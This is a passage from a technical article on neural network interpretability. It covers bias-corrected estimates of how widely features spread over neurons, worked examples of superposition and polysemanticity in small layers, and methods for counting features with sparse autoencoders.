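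Averaging over several runs reduces the distortion from noise more if the vectors are averaged before the participation ratio is computed. Suppose that ten independent runs each have errors of 3 percent and a participation ratio of about 14. The average of the ten ratios is also about 14, but averaging the ten vectors first reduces the errors to 0.95 percent and the participation ratio to 1.6.

### Samples of counts

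Some shares come from counts, as in ecology. For example, a researcher could record which neuron is most active on each of N inputs that have the feature, and use the proportions as shares. A small sample then makes the feature look more concentrated than it is, whereas a noise floor makes it look more widely spread.

The reason is that an observed proportion fᵢ varies around the true share pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, and squaring turns this variation into a positive error. On average,

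Σfᵢ² = λ + (1 − λ)/N

where λ is the true Simpson index. With 100 equally frequent neurons and 50 inputs, λ is 0.01 but the observed sum averages 0.0298. An effective number of 100 therefore looks like about 34.

Simpson's correction in *Measurement of Diversity* is

λ̂ = Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where nᵢ is the number of observations in group i. A sample of N observations contains N(N − 1)/2 different pairs, and Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/2 of them are pairs from the same group. The formula is therefore the proportion of matching pairs. The uncorrected sum also pairs each observation with itself, and such a pair always matches.

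If ten inputs give the counts 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the uncorrected effective number is 3.85. The correction gives λ̂ = 16/90 and an effective number of 5.6. This is more than the five neurons observed, which is reasonable because two of them appeared only once, so the sample probably missed others.

For a feature vector with these five entries, the result would depend on the unit of activation. Halving the unit doubles the entries and lowers the "corrected" number from 5.6 to 4.5.

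Simpson also gave the variance of λ̂, but it depends on the true shares. Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, derived an unbiased estimate of this variance that uses matching triples as well as matching pairs. In simulations with 1,000 species, the new estimate had less bias and less scatter than the existing methods. A popular method that resamples from a reconstructed population had the most bias and the most scatter.

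The choice between the new estimate and the resampling method affects conclusions. In a dataset of plants at 20 sites in Dutch dune meadows, Tiffeau-Mayer found that 44 percent of the pairs of sites had error bars that did not overlap when he used the new estimate, compared with only 29 percent when he used resampling.

Although λ̂ is unbiased, its reciprocal overestimates the effective number on average, and is infinite if the sample contains no two observations from the same group. With 1,000 equally frequent groups, it takes about 45 observations to expect one such pair.

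### Why low orders are hard to estimate

Hill numbers of low order depend on rare groups, and small samples miss many of them. Even a very large sample may seriously underestimate the number of species (Lande 1996, *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*). Of the three most common measures (the number of species, the Shannon entropy and the Simpson index), only the Simpson index has an unbiased estimator.

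CRAN's *Alpha Diversity*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, gives a standard correction for the Shannon entropy. It adds (S − 1)/2n to the observed entropy, where S is the number of species and n is the sample size. In the guide's woodland example, the correction raises the entropy from 2.408 to 2.464 and the effective number from 11.1 to 11.8. Its weakness is that the true S is usually unknown, and the sample undercounts species for the same reason that it underestimates entropy.

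Theorists have worked out how many observations each order needs in the worst case. Wang (2026), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, completed the answer for orders that are not whole numbers. The requirement is to estimate the Rényi entropy, the logarithm of the Hill number, to within a fixed error, so the Hill number is accurate to within a fixed factor. The last column shows the growth rates for 3,072 groups without their constant factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful:

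| Order | Growth with the number of groups d | For d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | d²/ln d | 1,200,000 |
| 1 | d/ln d | 380 |
| 2 | √d | 55 |
| 3 | d^(2/3) | 210 |
| ∞ | d ln d | 25,000 |

Order 2 is the easiest to estimate because counting matching pairs of observations gives an unbiased estimate of Σpᵢ². Order 3 requires matching triples, which are less common. Counting matches doesn't work for an order like 2.001, which needs about as many observations as order 1. *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that this jump is possible, even though the entropy changes continuously with the order, because the difference between the entropies of orders 2 and 2.001 can become arbitrarily large as the number of groups grows.

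*Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) gives the figure for infinite order. This order is much harder to estimate than order 2 because it depends on the single largest share. If all the shares are nearly equal, chance will make one of several thousand groups look unusually common, unless the sample contains many observations of every group.

### Too few inputs for a spectrum

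The spectral participation ratio also suffers from matching an observation with itself. To see this, define the similarity of inputs i and j as the average, over all neurons, of the product of their activations:

Kᵢⱼ = (1/Q) Σ xᵢₐ xⱼₐ

where xᵢₐ is the activation of neuron a on input i, and Q is the number of neurons. Without mean subtraction, the spectral participation ratio is the squared average of Kᵢᵢ divided by the average of Kᵢⱼ² over all pairs of inputs. With P inputs there are P² pairs, and in P of them an input is paired with itself. Suppose that every Kᵢᵢ equals k, and that Kᵢⱼ² averages k²/γ for two different inputs, where γ is the true participation ratio. Then

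1/PR = 1/P + (1 − 1/P)/γ

which is close to 1/P + 1/γ if γ is large.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a sample of neurons has the same effect as a sample of inputs. If P, Q and the true value are all large, the average of the inverse estimate is approximately

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/truth

For a true value of 200, with 500 inputs and 768 neurons, the right-hand side is 0.0020 + 0.0013 + 0.0050 = 0.0083, so the estimate is 1/0.0083, or about 120.

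In this rule, the true value is that of an unlimited population of neurons from which the 768 are a random sample. That makes sense for a brain recording, but in an artificial network the 768 neurons may be the whole layer, and the 1/Q term is then part of the quantity we want to measure. With unlimited inputs, this layer would have a participation ratio of 1/(0.0013 + 0.0050), or about 159. The difference between 120 and 159 is the error that more data could remove.

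The simple rule also assumes that all inputs produce about the same overall activity and that the neurons are about equally active. The general version replaces P and Q with effective numbers, which are the order-2 Hill numbers of the inputs' and the neurons' shares of the total squared activation. If a few very active neurons reduce the effective number of neurons in the example from 768 to 77, the estimate falls from 120 to about 50.

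Chun and colleagues correct the bias as Simpson did, by leaving out every product in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice by coincidence. Subtracting each neuron's mean brings further inputs into the formula, so the full version averages over sets of up to four different inputs. This makes the numerator and the denominator unbiased. Their ratio is still biased, but usually much less than before the correction.

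In a first test on artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the estimator came close to 50 for a wide range of sample sizes. By the simple rule, the usual estimate from 200 inputs and 100 neurons would be about 29 even without noise.

The researchers then used recordings of responses to natural images from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and humans. The true dimension of these responses is unknown, so they checked whether an estimate stayed the same when they used only part of the data. A stable estimate can still be wrong, but one that changes with the sample size must be wrong at some sizes. The estimate corrected for both the sample of images and the sample of neurons was by far the most stable in all four datasets. When they corrected only for the sample of images, the estimate still rose with the number of neurons, and when they corrected only for the sample of neurons,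 it still rose with the number of images.

The language-model test used Llama 3 and translations of the same 483 sentences into nine languages. For each sentence, Chun and colleagues took the 4,096-dimensional representation of the last token. Correcting for the inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, and correcting for the neurons alone worked as badly as no correction. This is what the rule predicts when there are far more neurons than inputs.

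With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. These had been hard to see because, under the rule, small samples shrink such differences. With 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 150 would give estimates of about 24 and 36, which differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.

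### Separating signal from noise with two measurements

When the activations are noisy, Chun and colleagues present the same inputs twice. In the formula, they replace each product of two activations of a neuron with the product of one activation from the first trial and one from the second. Suppose the true activation is x and the errors in the two trials are independent with mean zero. The expected product is then x², whereas the expected square of a single measurement is x² plus the variance of the error.

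The method fails if the two trials share an error, for example because the recording equipment drifts slowly. Chun and colleagues suggest using more trials and averaging over all pairs. This helps if only neighbouring trials share errors, but an error common to all trials is present in every pair, so it does not average out.

An artificial network normally gives the same activations for the same input, but an average of its activations over a limited sample of inputs still contains sampling error. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), each row of the activation table is the average state for one token over a limited number of contexts. The averaging error adds roughly the same variance in all 768 directions, which raises the participation ratio. If the true ratio is 100 and the error adds a tenth of the true variance in total, the measured ratio is 118.

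This bias is especially troublesome when comparing models. Oskin found that the variance of a token's state across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, and was higher in better models. To remove the bias, Oskin split the contexts into two halves and calculated the covariance between the tables from each half. This changed each run's participation ratio by less than one, so noise did not explain why the ratio was around 100 in successful runs but only 30 to 46 in failed ones. The split does not correct for a limited sample of tokens, because the same tokens appear in both halves.

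### A procedure for a single feature vector

The same idea works for the spread of a feature over neurons. One first divides the labelled inputs into separate groups and estimates the feature vector in each. The scarce examples of the concept must be divided too, because groups that reuse the same 50 examples share the errors those examples cause. In text, each document should stay within one group because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

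With four groups and estimates a, b, c and d, the corrected participation ratio is

PR = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)(Σ cᵢdᵢ) / Σ aᵢbᵢcᵢdᵢ

The errors in the four estimates are independent, so the expected value of the numerator is (Σvᵢ²)² and that of the denominator is Σvᵢ⁴. In the example with 3,072 neurons, dividing the data into quarters doubles the error in each estimate to 2 percent. The corrected value is still 1.00, give or take 0.03, while the ordinary formula gives 1.7 on all the data.

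When errors are larger, it helps to use more groups and average the numerator and the denominator over every choice of four. For example, if the true value is 1 and the error from all the data is 10 percent, the ordinary formula gives 523. Estimates from a single set of four groups scatter by roughly 7 around the true value, and averaging over all choices of four from 20 groups reduces the scatter to about 2. The estimate can be negative, which is a sign that there is not enough data.

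There is no equally simple correction for order 1, because some of the products aᵢbᵢ are negative and have no logarithm. For the total amplitude, a partial remedy is to take the sign of each entry from one half of the data and its value from the other:

T = Σ sign(aᵢ) bᵢ

On neurons that don't carry the feature, positive and negative terms cancel on average. In the example, the total is then 1, with a standard error of about 0.8, instead of 25.5. If 300 neurons have real entries of 0.05, the total is about 16, which is correct. The method can distinguish a weak tail from noise, but it underestimates entries smaller than their standard errors because their estimated signs are often wrong.

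The next step is to shuffle the labels between documents, recalculate the vector, and repeat this several hundred times to see what the procedure gives when there is no feature. The largest of 3,072 entries of pure noise is typically a little under four standard errors, so a neuron at ten standard errors clearly responds to the feature, even when the participation ratio is unusable.

The shuffled vectors are also a better baseline than the random-direction value of N/3, because they reflect differences in scale between neurons. If 30 of the 3,072 neurons vary ten times as much as the rest, the shuffled vectors have a participation ratio of about 40 instead of 1,024. An uncorrected value of 40 for the real labels would then not show that the feature is concentrated.

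The usual bootstrap, which resamples the inputs with replacement, can give a misleading confidence interval because it adds noise to that already in the data. In the example, the ordinary participation ratio of the resampled vectors is about 2.6, and an interval around that value could exclude both the true value, 1, and the original estimate, 1.7. Resampling before dividing the data into groups can also put copies of one input in different groups, which makes the groups' errors dependent.

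A safer method is the jackknife. One leaves out each of the G groups in turn, recalculates the corrected value and estimates the standard error as

SE = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ (D₍g₎ − D̄)² )

where D₍g₎ is the value without group g and D̄ is the average of these values. To compare two features, one should apply the formula to the difference between their values, using the same groups for both, since errors that affect both features alike then cancel.

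For a sparse autoencoder, the re-estimates have to come from autoencoders of the same size trained on separate data, with their decoder columns matched before comparison. Columns without a close match need to be reported separately, because dropping them would leave only the features that are easiest to recover, and these may differ in spread from the rest.

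## What a spread figure implies about monosemanticity and superposition

A participation ratio describes a single feature, however accurately one estimates it. We can't infer from concentrated features that neurons are monosemantic, or from spread-out features that a layer uses superposition. There are counterexamples to both inferences in layers small enough to write out in full.

### Four small layers

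Each of these layers has four neurons. Every feature vector has length 1, and the features' strengths vary independently with equal variance.

- Layer (a) has four features, each on its own neuron.
- Layer (b) is the distributed layer from the earlier comparison of spectral measures: the same four features after a rotation by a Hadamard matrix, which spreads each of them equally over all four neurons. Its first feature vector is ½(1, 1, 1, 1).
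- Layer (c) has eight features in pairs. One feature of each pair raises a neuron's activation and the other lowers it, so the vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on.
- Layer (d) has a single feature, copied equally onto all four neurons: ½(1, 1, 1, 1).

In the table of features by neurons, the participation ratio of a row gives the neurons per feature, and that of a column gives the features per neuron. In layer (c), for example, the column for neuron 1 contains 1, −1 and six zeros, so its participation ratio is 2. Features per dimension is the number of features divided by the number of neurons.

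| Layer | Neurons per feature | Features per neuron | Spectral participation ratio | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) one neuron each | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (b) rotated | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (c) opposite pairs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (d) one feature, copied | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only layer (c) has superposition, yet its features are as concentrated as those of layer (a). The spectral participation ratio, which rotation cannot change, is also the same for layers (a), (b) and (c).

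One might doubt that layer (c) really represents eight features, since a neuron at zero could mean that both features of a pair are absent or that both are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how much this matters. Suppose that each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p. Applying ReLU to the neuron's activation recovers one feature, and applying it to the negative of the activation recovers the other. Both readings are correct unless the two features are on together, which happens with probability p². As each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), the share of its variance that the reading explains is

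R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.95 for features that are on 5 percent of the time and 0 for features that are on half of the time. Layer (c) therefore represents eight features only if they are rare. (A ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation, so the layer also needs neurons like those of a gated MLP.)

In every row of the table, features per neuron equals neurons per feature times features per dimension, because both sides come from counting the same non-zero entries, once by column and once by row. The rule is always exact for the average numbers of non-zero entries, but for participation ratios it requires entries of equal size. A feature's spread therefore cannot determine whether neurons are polysemantic, because that also depends on how many features share the layer.

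### Which inferences hold

If the table is complete, the four layers are enough to refute six inferences, and simple counting arguments prove four others.

| Inference | Holds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is on one neuron, so every neuron is monosemantic | no | layer (c) |
| Every feature is on one neuron, so there is no superposition | no | layer (c) |
| Features are spread out, so neurons are polysemantic | no | layer (d) |
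| Features are spread out, so there is superposition | no | layers (b) and (d) |
| Neurons are polysemantic, so there is superposition | no | layer (b) |
| Every neuron is monosemantic, so every feature is on one neuron | no | layer (d) |
| There are more features than neurons, so some neuron is polysemantic | yes | too few neurons for one each |
| Every neuron is monosemantic, so there is no superposition | yes | features share no neurons |
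| The features' participation ratios add up to more than the number of neurons, so some neuron carries several features | yes | the features must share neurons |
| There are more than twice as many features as neurons, all in different directions, so some feature is on several neurons | yes | too few single-neuron directions |

The first valid inference comes from the pigeonhole principle, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses to explain why superposition forces neurons to be polysemantic. Each feature needs at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must carry at least two features. A layer with only monosemantic neurons therefore has no superposition. Its feature vectors are also perpendicular, because no two of them have a non-zero entry on the same neuron.

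The most useful inference from measured spread is that if the participation ratios of a layer's features add up to more than the layer's width, at least one neuron carries more than one feature. A feature's participation ratio never exceeds its number of non-zero entries, and if no neuron carried two features, those numbers would add up to at most the width. For example, ten features with participation ratios of 60 add up to 600, so in a layer of 512 neurons at least two of them must share a neuron. This holds even if the table of features is incomplete, because finding more features can only raise the sum. But the ratios need to be corrected for noise first, since a noise floor also raises the sum.

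Superposition can also imply spread. A feature on a single neuron can only raise or lower that neuron's activation, so there are only 2N such directions for N neurons. Layer (c) has four neurons and already uses all eight directions, so a ninth feature in a new direction would have to involve at least two neurons.

A table that omits some features can make a polysemantic layer look monosemantic. If a researcher finds only the four features of layer (c) that raise activations, the table is identical to that of layer (a). If the researcher finds only the first feature of layer (b), the table is identical to that of layer (d). In both cases, the participation ratios of the known features are correct, but the conclusions drawn from the table about neurons are wrong.

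### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Layer (b) shows that polysemanticity without superposition is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would produce it when a nonlinear function favors features that align with neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* offers several explanations.

Neurons can be polysemantic because training stopped at a good solution that isn't the simplest one. One essay describes small networks trained on tasks such as taking the absolute value of each entry in a sparse vector. A perfect solution with features on separate neurons exists for these tasks, but the networks consistently reached imperfect ones. Much wider networks solved the task perfectly, but their neurons were still polysemantic. When features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

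The computation itself may also require mixed neurons. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²)

and approximate each square with ReLU neurons. A network with four neurons learned roughly this solution. Each of its neurons responds to both x and y, although there are only two inputs to represent. Whether such a neuron is polysemantic depends on the choice of features, since it responds to only one of the quantities x + y and x − y.

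Nonlinear features, which have no single row in the table, are another possible cause. The essay cites Anthropic experiments in which forcing a one-layer transformer's activations to be sparse could lead it to use nonlinear representations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which reported the experiment with the cougar and the fire screen, likewise treats superposition as a possible cause of only some polysemantic neurons.

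In a compositional code, the information is in the combination of active neurons. Three neurons that are either on or off can distinguish eight categories if each category has a binary number and each neuron represents one digit. Each neuron is then on for four categories, which may have nothing else in common. If the categories are the features, the code represents eight features in three dimensions, but if the binary digits are the features, there are only three and every neuron is monosemantic. The known constructions often need extremely large or small weights, so training is unlikely to find them. A network that memorises large amounts of unstructured data might still learn something similar, and a reviewer of the essay pointed out that no existing technique could clearly distinguish this from other causes of polysemanticity.

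These arguments establish that polysemanticity can arise without superposition, but not how often it does. The essay gives no clear example from a real model, and it describes superposition as the probable cause of a substantial part of polysemanticity in practice. Correlated features or products of inputs also do not readily explain a language-model neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

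### Collisions by chance

A more specific mechanism is chance at the start of training. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes an autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron. A penalty on the sum of the absolute activations makes large weights grow at the expense of small ones until each feature is on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

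With n features and m neurons, any two features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so one expects about n²/2m collisions. In half of them the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and training shrinks one or both weights. In the other half the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the features stay together. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

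n²/4m

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons confirmed this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest, where there are sixteen times as many neurons as features. The expected number falls to 1 only at 16,384 neurons.

Every feature in this model ends up with a participation ratio close to 1. A researcher who took this as evidence of monosemantic neurons would be wrong about a quarter of the neurons at the smallest width. Whether the colliding pairs are in superposition depends on the definition. The usual definition requires more features than dimensions, which this model does not have. The definition Shi and colleagues adopt requires only that features overlap and that a single decoder can recover each accurately, so it can apply to a colliding pair even when other neurons are unused.

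A commenter on the report objected that the inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron did no harm, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features do rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. They also acknowledged that penalties on activations are not the usual reason features align with neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues later identified noise in the neurons as a further cause. The mechanism is well established in small models, but nobody can infer from them how many polysemantic neurons in a language model arose by chance.

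### Redundancy under dropout

A feature may also spread over many neurons because copies protect it from dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step. If dropout switches off 20 percent, a feature on one neuron disappears with probability 0.2, while a feature copied onto four neurons, as in layer (d), disappears entirely with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

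Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate how much information survives dropout across a whole network. Suppose a layer can carry an amount of information C without dropout, and dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons. Without redundancy, about C(1 − D)^L survives L layers. With an error-correcting code, about C(1 − D) survives, regardless of depth. For five layers and 20 percent dropout, these are 33 and 80 percent of C. In their image networks, more dropout generally made the eigenvalues of the activations fall faster, which is consistent with redundancy.

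They conclude that dropout discourages a monosemantic code. But layer (d) is both redundant and monosemantic, so redundancy forces neurons to be polysemantic only if there are too many features for each to have its own neurons. In a layer of 100 neurons, 25 features can have four neurons each without sharing any.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered their count of effective features, although one might expect such spreading to come with more superposition. They suggested that the copies use up room that other features would have occupied. In the table's terms, dropout would then raise neurons per feature and lower features per dimension. Their product, features per neuron, could rise or fall.

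But spreading features across neurons does not by itself reduce the number of features a layer can represent. Layer (b) has as many features as layer (a), with each feature on four neurons instead of one. If one neuron in layer (b) fails, the other three can still identify a single active feature and its strength, but three activations cannot determine the strengths of four features that are active together. Reliable protection for inputs with many active features therefore requires fewer features, while rare features can get some protection from rotation alone.

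### Competition for capacity

When a layer has too few dimensions for all the useful features, something has to determine which of them get a dimension to themselves. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is its feature vector and the sum includes the feature itself. The capacity is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to all the others and falls as they overlap with it. It is ½ for each feature in layer (c) and 1 for each feature in the other three layers. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality".

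The loss is lowest when a small increase in capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if that increase would reduce the loss by more than this amount even at Cᵢ = 1, and no capacity if it would reduce the loss by less even at Cᵢ = 0.

Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its importance. The strengths are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k. (This is the kurtosis of a feature's strength across inputs, not of its vector's entries across neurons.) For k above 3, the best capacities are

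Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The number λ is chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. For k of 3 or less, the most important features get a full dimension each and the rest get nothing.

The kurtosis rises as features become rarer. For a feature that is active with probability p, and whose strength is then uniformly distributed around zero, it is 1.8/p. Four such features in a layer of two neurons would get these capacities:

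| Importance | Active on 20 percent of inputs (k = 9) | Active on 60 percent or more (k ≤ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The account predicts which features have their own dimension, but a dimension need not be a neuron. Suppose that, among the features active on 20 percent of inputs, the most important is on neuron 1 and the next two are on neuron 2 with opposite signs. All three then have a participation ratio of 1. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees raises all three ratios to 2 without changing the capacities or the loss. The loss stays the same because the network sums the squares of its two neurons, which gives the squared length of the activation vector, and rotation doesn't change that length.

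Predicting concentration requires the further assumption that something, such as an elementwise nonlinear function, aligns features with neurons. The most important features should then have dedicated, monosemantic neurons. Features of middling importance should share neurons, and how widely they spread depends on their arrangement. Two opposite features can both lie on one neuron, but three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane cannot each lie on a single neuron. However they are rotated, the average reciprocal of their participation ratios is 0.75, so at least one feature has a ratio of 4/3 or more.

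Elhage and colleagues observed such a progression in a model with ten features and five ReLU neurons. The neurons changed from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. Once each feature was active on at most 4 percent of inputs, every feature was represented by a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has a different pair, every neuron carries four features.

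The account thus predicts that, in a trained network, common features with a large effect on the loss will be more concentrated than rare ones with a small effect. A naive test would be biased in favour of this prediction because researchers have fewer examples of rare features, so the estimated vectors for those features contain more noise and look more widely spread. The test should use equal numbers of examples for each feature or participation ratios corrected for noise.

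The assumption that features are independent is also a serious limitation. Capacity treats every overlap as a loss, but overlap between related features can help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a text autoencoder that reconstructed the feature for the word "Christmas" at only 0.2 of its true value when no other feature was present. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". Two important, related features might therefore share neurons even if there is room to separate them.

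### Evidence for each claim

Showing that a neuron is monosemantic requires examining everything that changes its activation, but researchers often inspect only the inputs that activate it most strongly. In layer (c), these inputs would reveal only one feature per neuron, because the other feature lowers the activation.

Calling a neuron polysemantic requires evidence that no single property of its inputs explains its responses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that inputs that seem to express different concepts may contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may only be detecting the word. The observer may also lack the concept that the inputs share. A comment on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer but also when two separated gases mix. A neuron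 that tracked entropy would look polysemantic to someone who knew only about temperature and gases.

Superposition requires more distinct features than dimensions and a decoder that can recover each feature. In layer (c), the best linear probe explains only half of a feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when features are rare. A mediocre linear probe score is therefore not evidence that a feature is absent.

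Sparse autoencoders may find directions that are easier to interpret than the neurons, but this doesn't establish superposition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, and layer (b) is a case where they could. The number of directions is also not a reliable count of features, because an autoencoder may split one feature into several or mix several into one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes both errors to features that often occur together, and argues that they can arise even in small autoencoders.

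Ruling out superposition is harder because the evidence must cover undiscovered features. One can look for a rotation that gives every known feature its own axis, as in layer (b), and then check whether the known features explain all the activity. Someone who knew only the four positive features of layer (c) would find such axes immediately, but would also see negative activations that those features could not produce.

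## Counting the features in a layer with sparse autoencoders

If one knows every feature vector in a layer, one can calculate how much of the layer each feature occupies. Elhage and colleagues did this for their toy models with feature dimensionality, the quantity that Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. Their own formula is

dimᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of feature i, ‖wᵢ‖ is its length, and ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors, including wᵢ itself, onto the direction of feature i, so it measures how many features share that direction.

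As with capacity, a feature at right angles to all the others gets 1, and two opposite features of equal length get ½ each. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the squared projection of each vector onto either of the others is ¼, so each gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few such fractions:

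| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

Each fraction is the number of dimensions the arrangement fills divided by its number of features, which is why the value can be read as a share of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model, but the formula applies to any arrangement.

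### A feature of negligible size

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* warns that feature dimensionality can give the full value of 1 to a feature that the layer barely represents. Its example is a two-neuron layer with the feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001).

The result arises because the audit's denominator uses the raw vector wᵢ instead of the original formula's unit vector ŵᵢ. For the third feature, the numerator is 2 × 10⁻¹² in both versions. With the raw vector, the denominator is also 2 × 10⁻¹², apart from a negligible term, so the ratio is 1. With the unit vector (0.707, 0.707), the denominator is ½ + ½ = 1, so the ratio is 2 × 10⁻¹², which is correctly close to zero for such a tiny feature.

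The original value is always ‖wᵢ‖² times the audit's value, so the two are equal for vectors of length 1. Two of the audit's software tests, one with perpendicular unit vectors and one with an opposite pair, therefore give the same result under either formula. A third test uses the tiny feature, but its expected result is 1, which is what the changed formula gives, so this test doesn't catch the change either.

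The change also affects one of the audit's findings. In a model with 160 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature was active on 1 percent of inputs, the audit's formula gave every feature about 0.08. This was below the threshold of 0.1 for features that the model might not represent at all, yet the squared length of the vectors averaged 1.40. The audit describes this as a third regime, "diffuse sharing". The original formula gives 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, which is ordinary superposition by the audit's thresholds. The dimensionalities cannot add up to more than 20, so their average cannot exceed 20/160 = 0.125, and 0.11 is close to that maximum.

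The warning is still correct in one special case. Shi and colleagues point out that any non-zero vector perpendicular to all the others scores 1, however short it is. If the only vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 0.000001), both features score 1. This cannot happen if the other features already span the whole space, but otherwise one has to check the lengths as well.

Unfinished training can also lower the values. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension. The audit still classified 82 percent of the rarest features as superposed after 1,500 training steps, but none after 8,000.

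The main obstacle in a trained language model is that nobody has a complete list of its features. Omitting a feature removes its term from the denominator and makes the others look less crowded. For example, if a researcher knows only one feature from each opposite pair, every known feature scores 1 instead of ½.

### From autoencoder activity to F/N

Bereska and colleagues use the directions of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute for the list of features, and measure how much the layer uses each one:

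1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Use the autoencoder to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of its directions, with strengths zᵢ.
3. For each direction, add up |zᵢ| over all inputs, and divide by the total for all directions to get its share pᵢ.
4. Calculate F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the Hill number of order 1.
5. Divide F by the number of neurons, N.

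This calculation uses the shares of features, not neurons, so F does not depend on how widely any single feature is spread. If five features have total strengths in the proportions 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, F is 4.35. In a layer of two neurons, F/N is 2.18. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of "virtual neurons" the layer simulates and define superposition as F/N above 1.

They use activity instead of the autoencoder's weights because some directions never become active. They use absolute strengths because training penalises the sum of the strengths, which acts as a budget for which the directions compete. According to their appendix, a direction's strength is its contribution to the reconstruction divided by the penalty coefficient λ. But setting the derivative of their loss to zero gives a different result. For an active direction dᵢ of length 1, the best strength is

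zᵢ = dᵢ · rᵢ − λ/2

where rᵢ is the part of the activation vector that the other directions leave unexplained. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active strength. Weak activations lose a larger proportion than strong ones, which tends to make the shares more uneven and F smaller.

The July 2026 audit measured this shrinkage in a toy model. It kept the same directions active and recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average for an autoencoder with this kind of penalty, and did not change on average for one that keeps only the k largest strengths. The two kinds of autoencoder can therefore give different values of F for the same layer.

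### The test on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The probability that a feature was absent from an input ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. They calculated reference values from each model's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 directions on 10,000 activation vectors from each model and calculated F/N from its activity. The correlation between these F/N values and the reference values was 0.94.

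The comparison measure was the sum of the squared weights divided by N. In a toy model, this is roughly the number of features per neuron, because each learned feature's vector has a length of about 1. On the autoencoders' weights, however, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the correct range was about 1 to 4.

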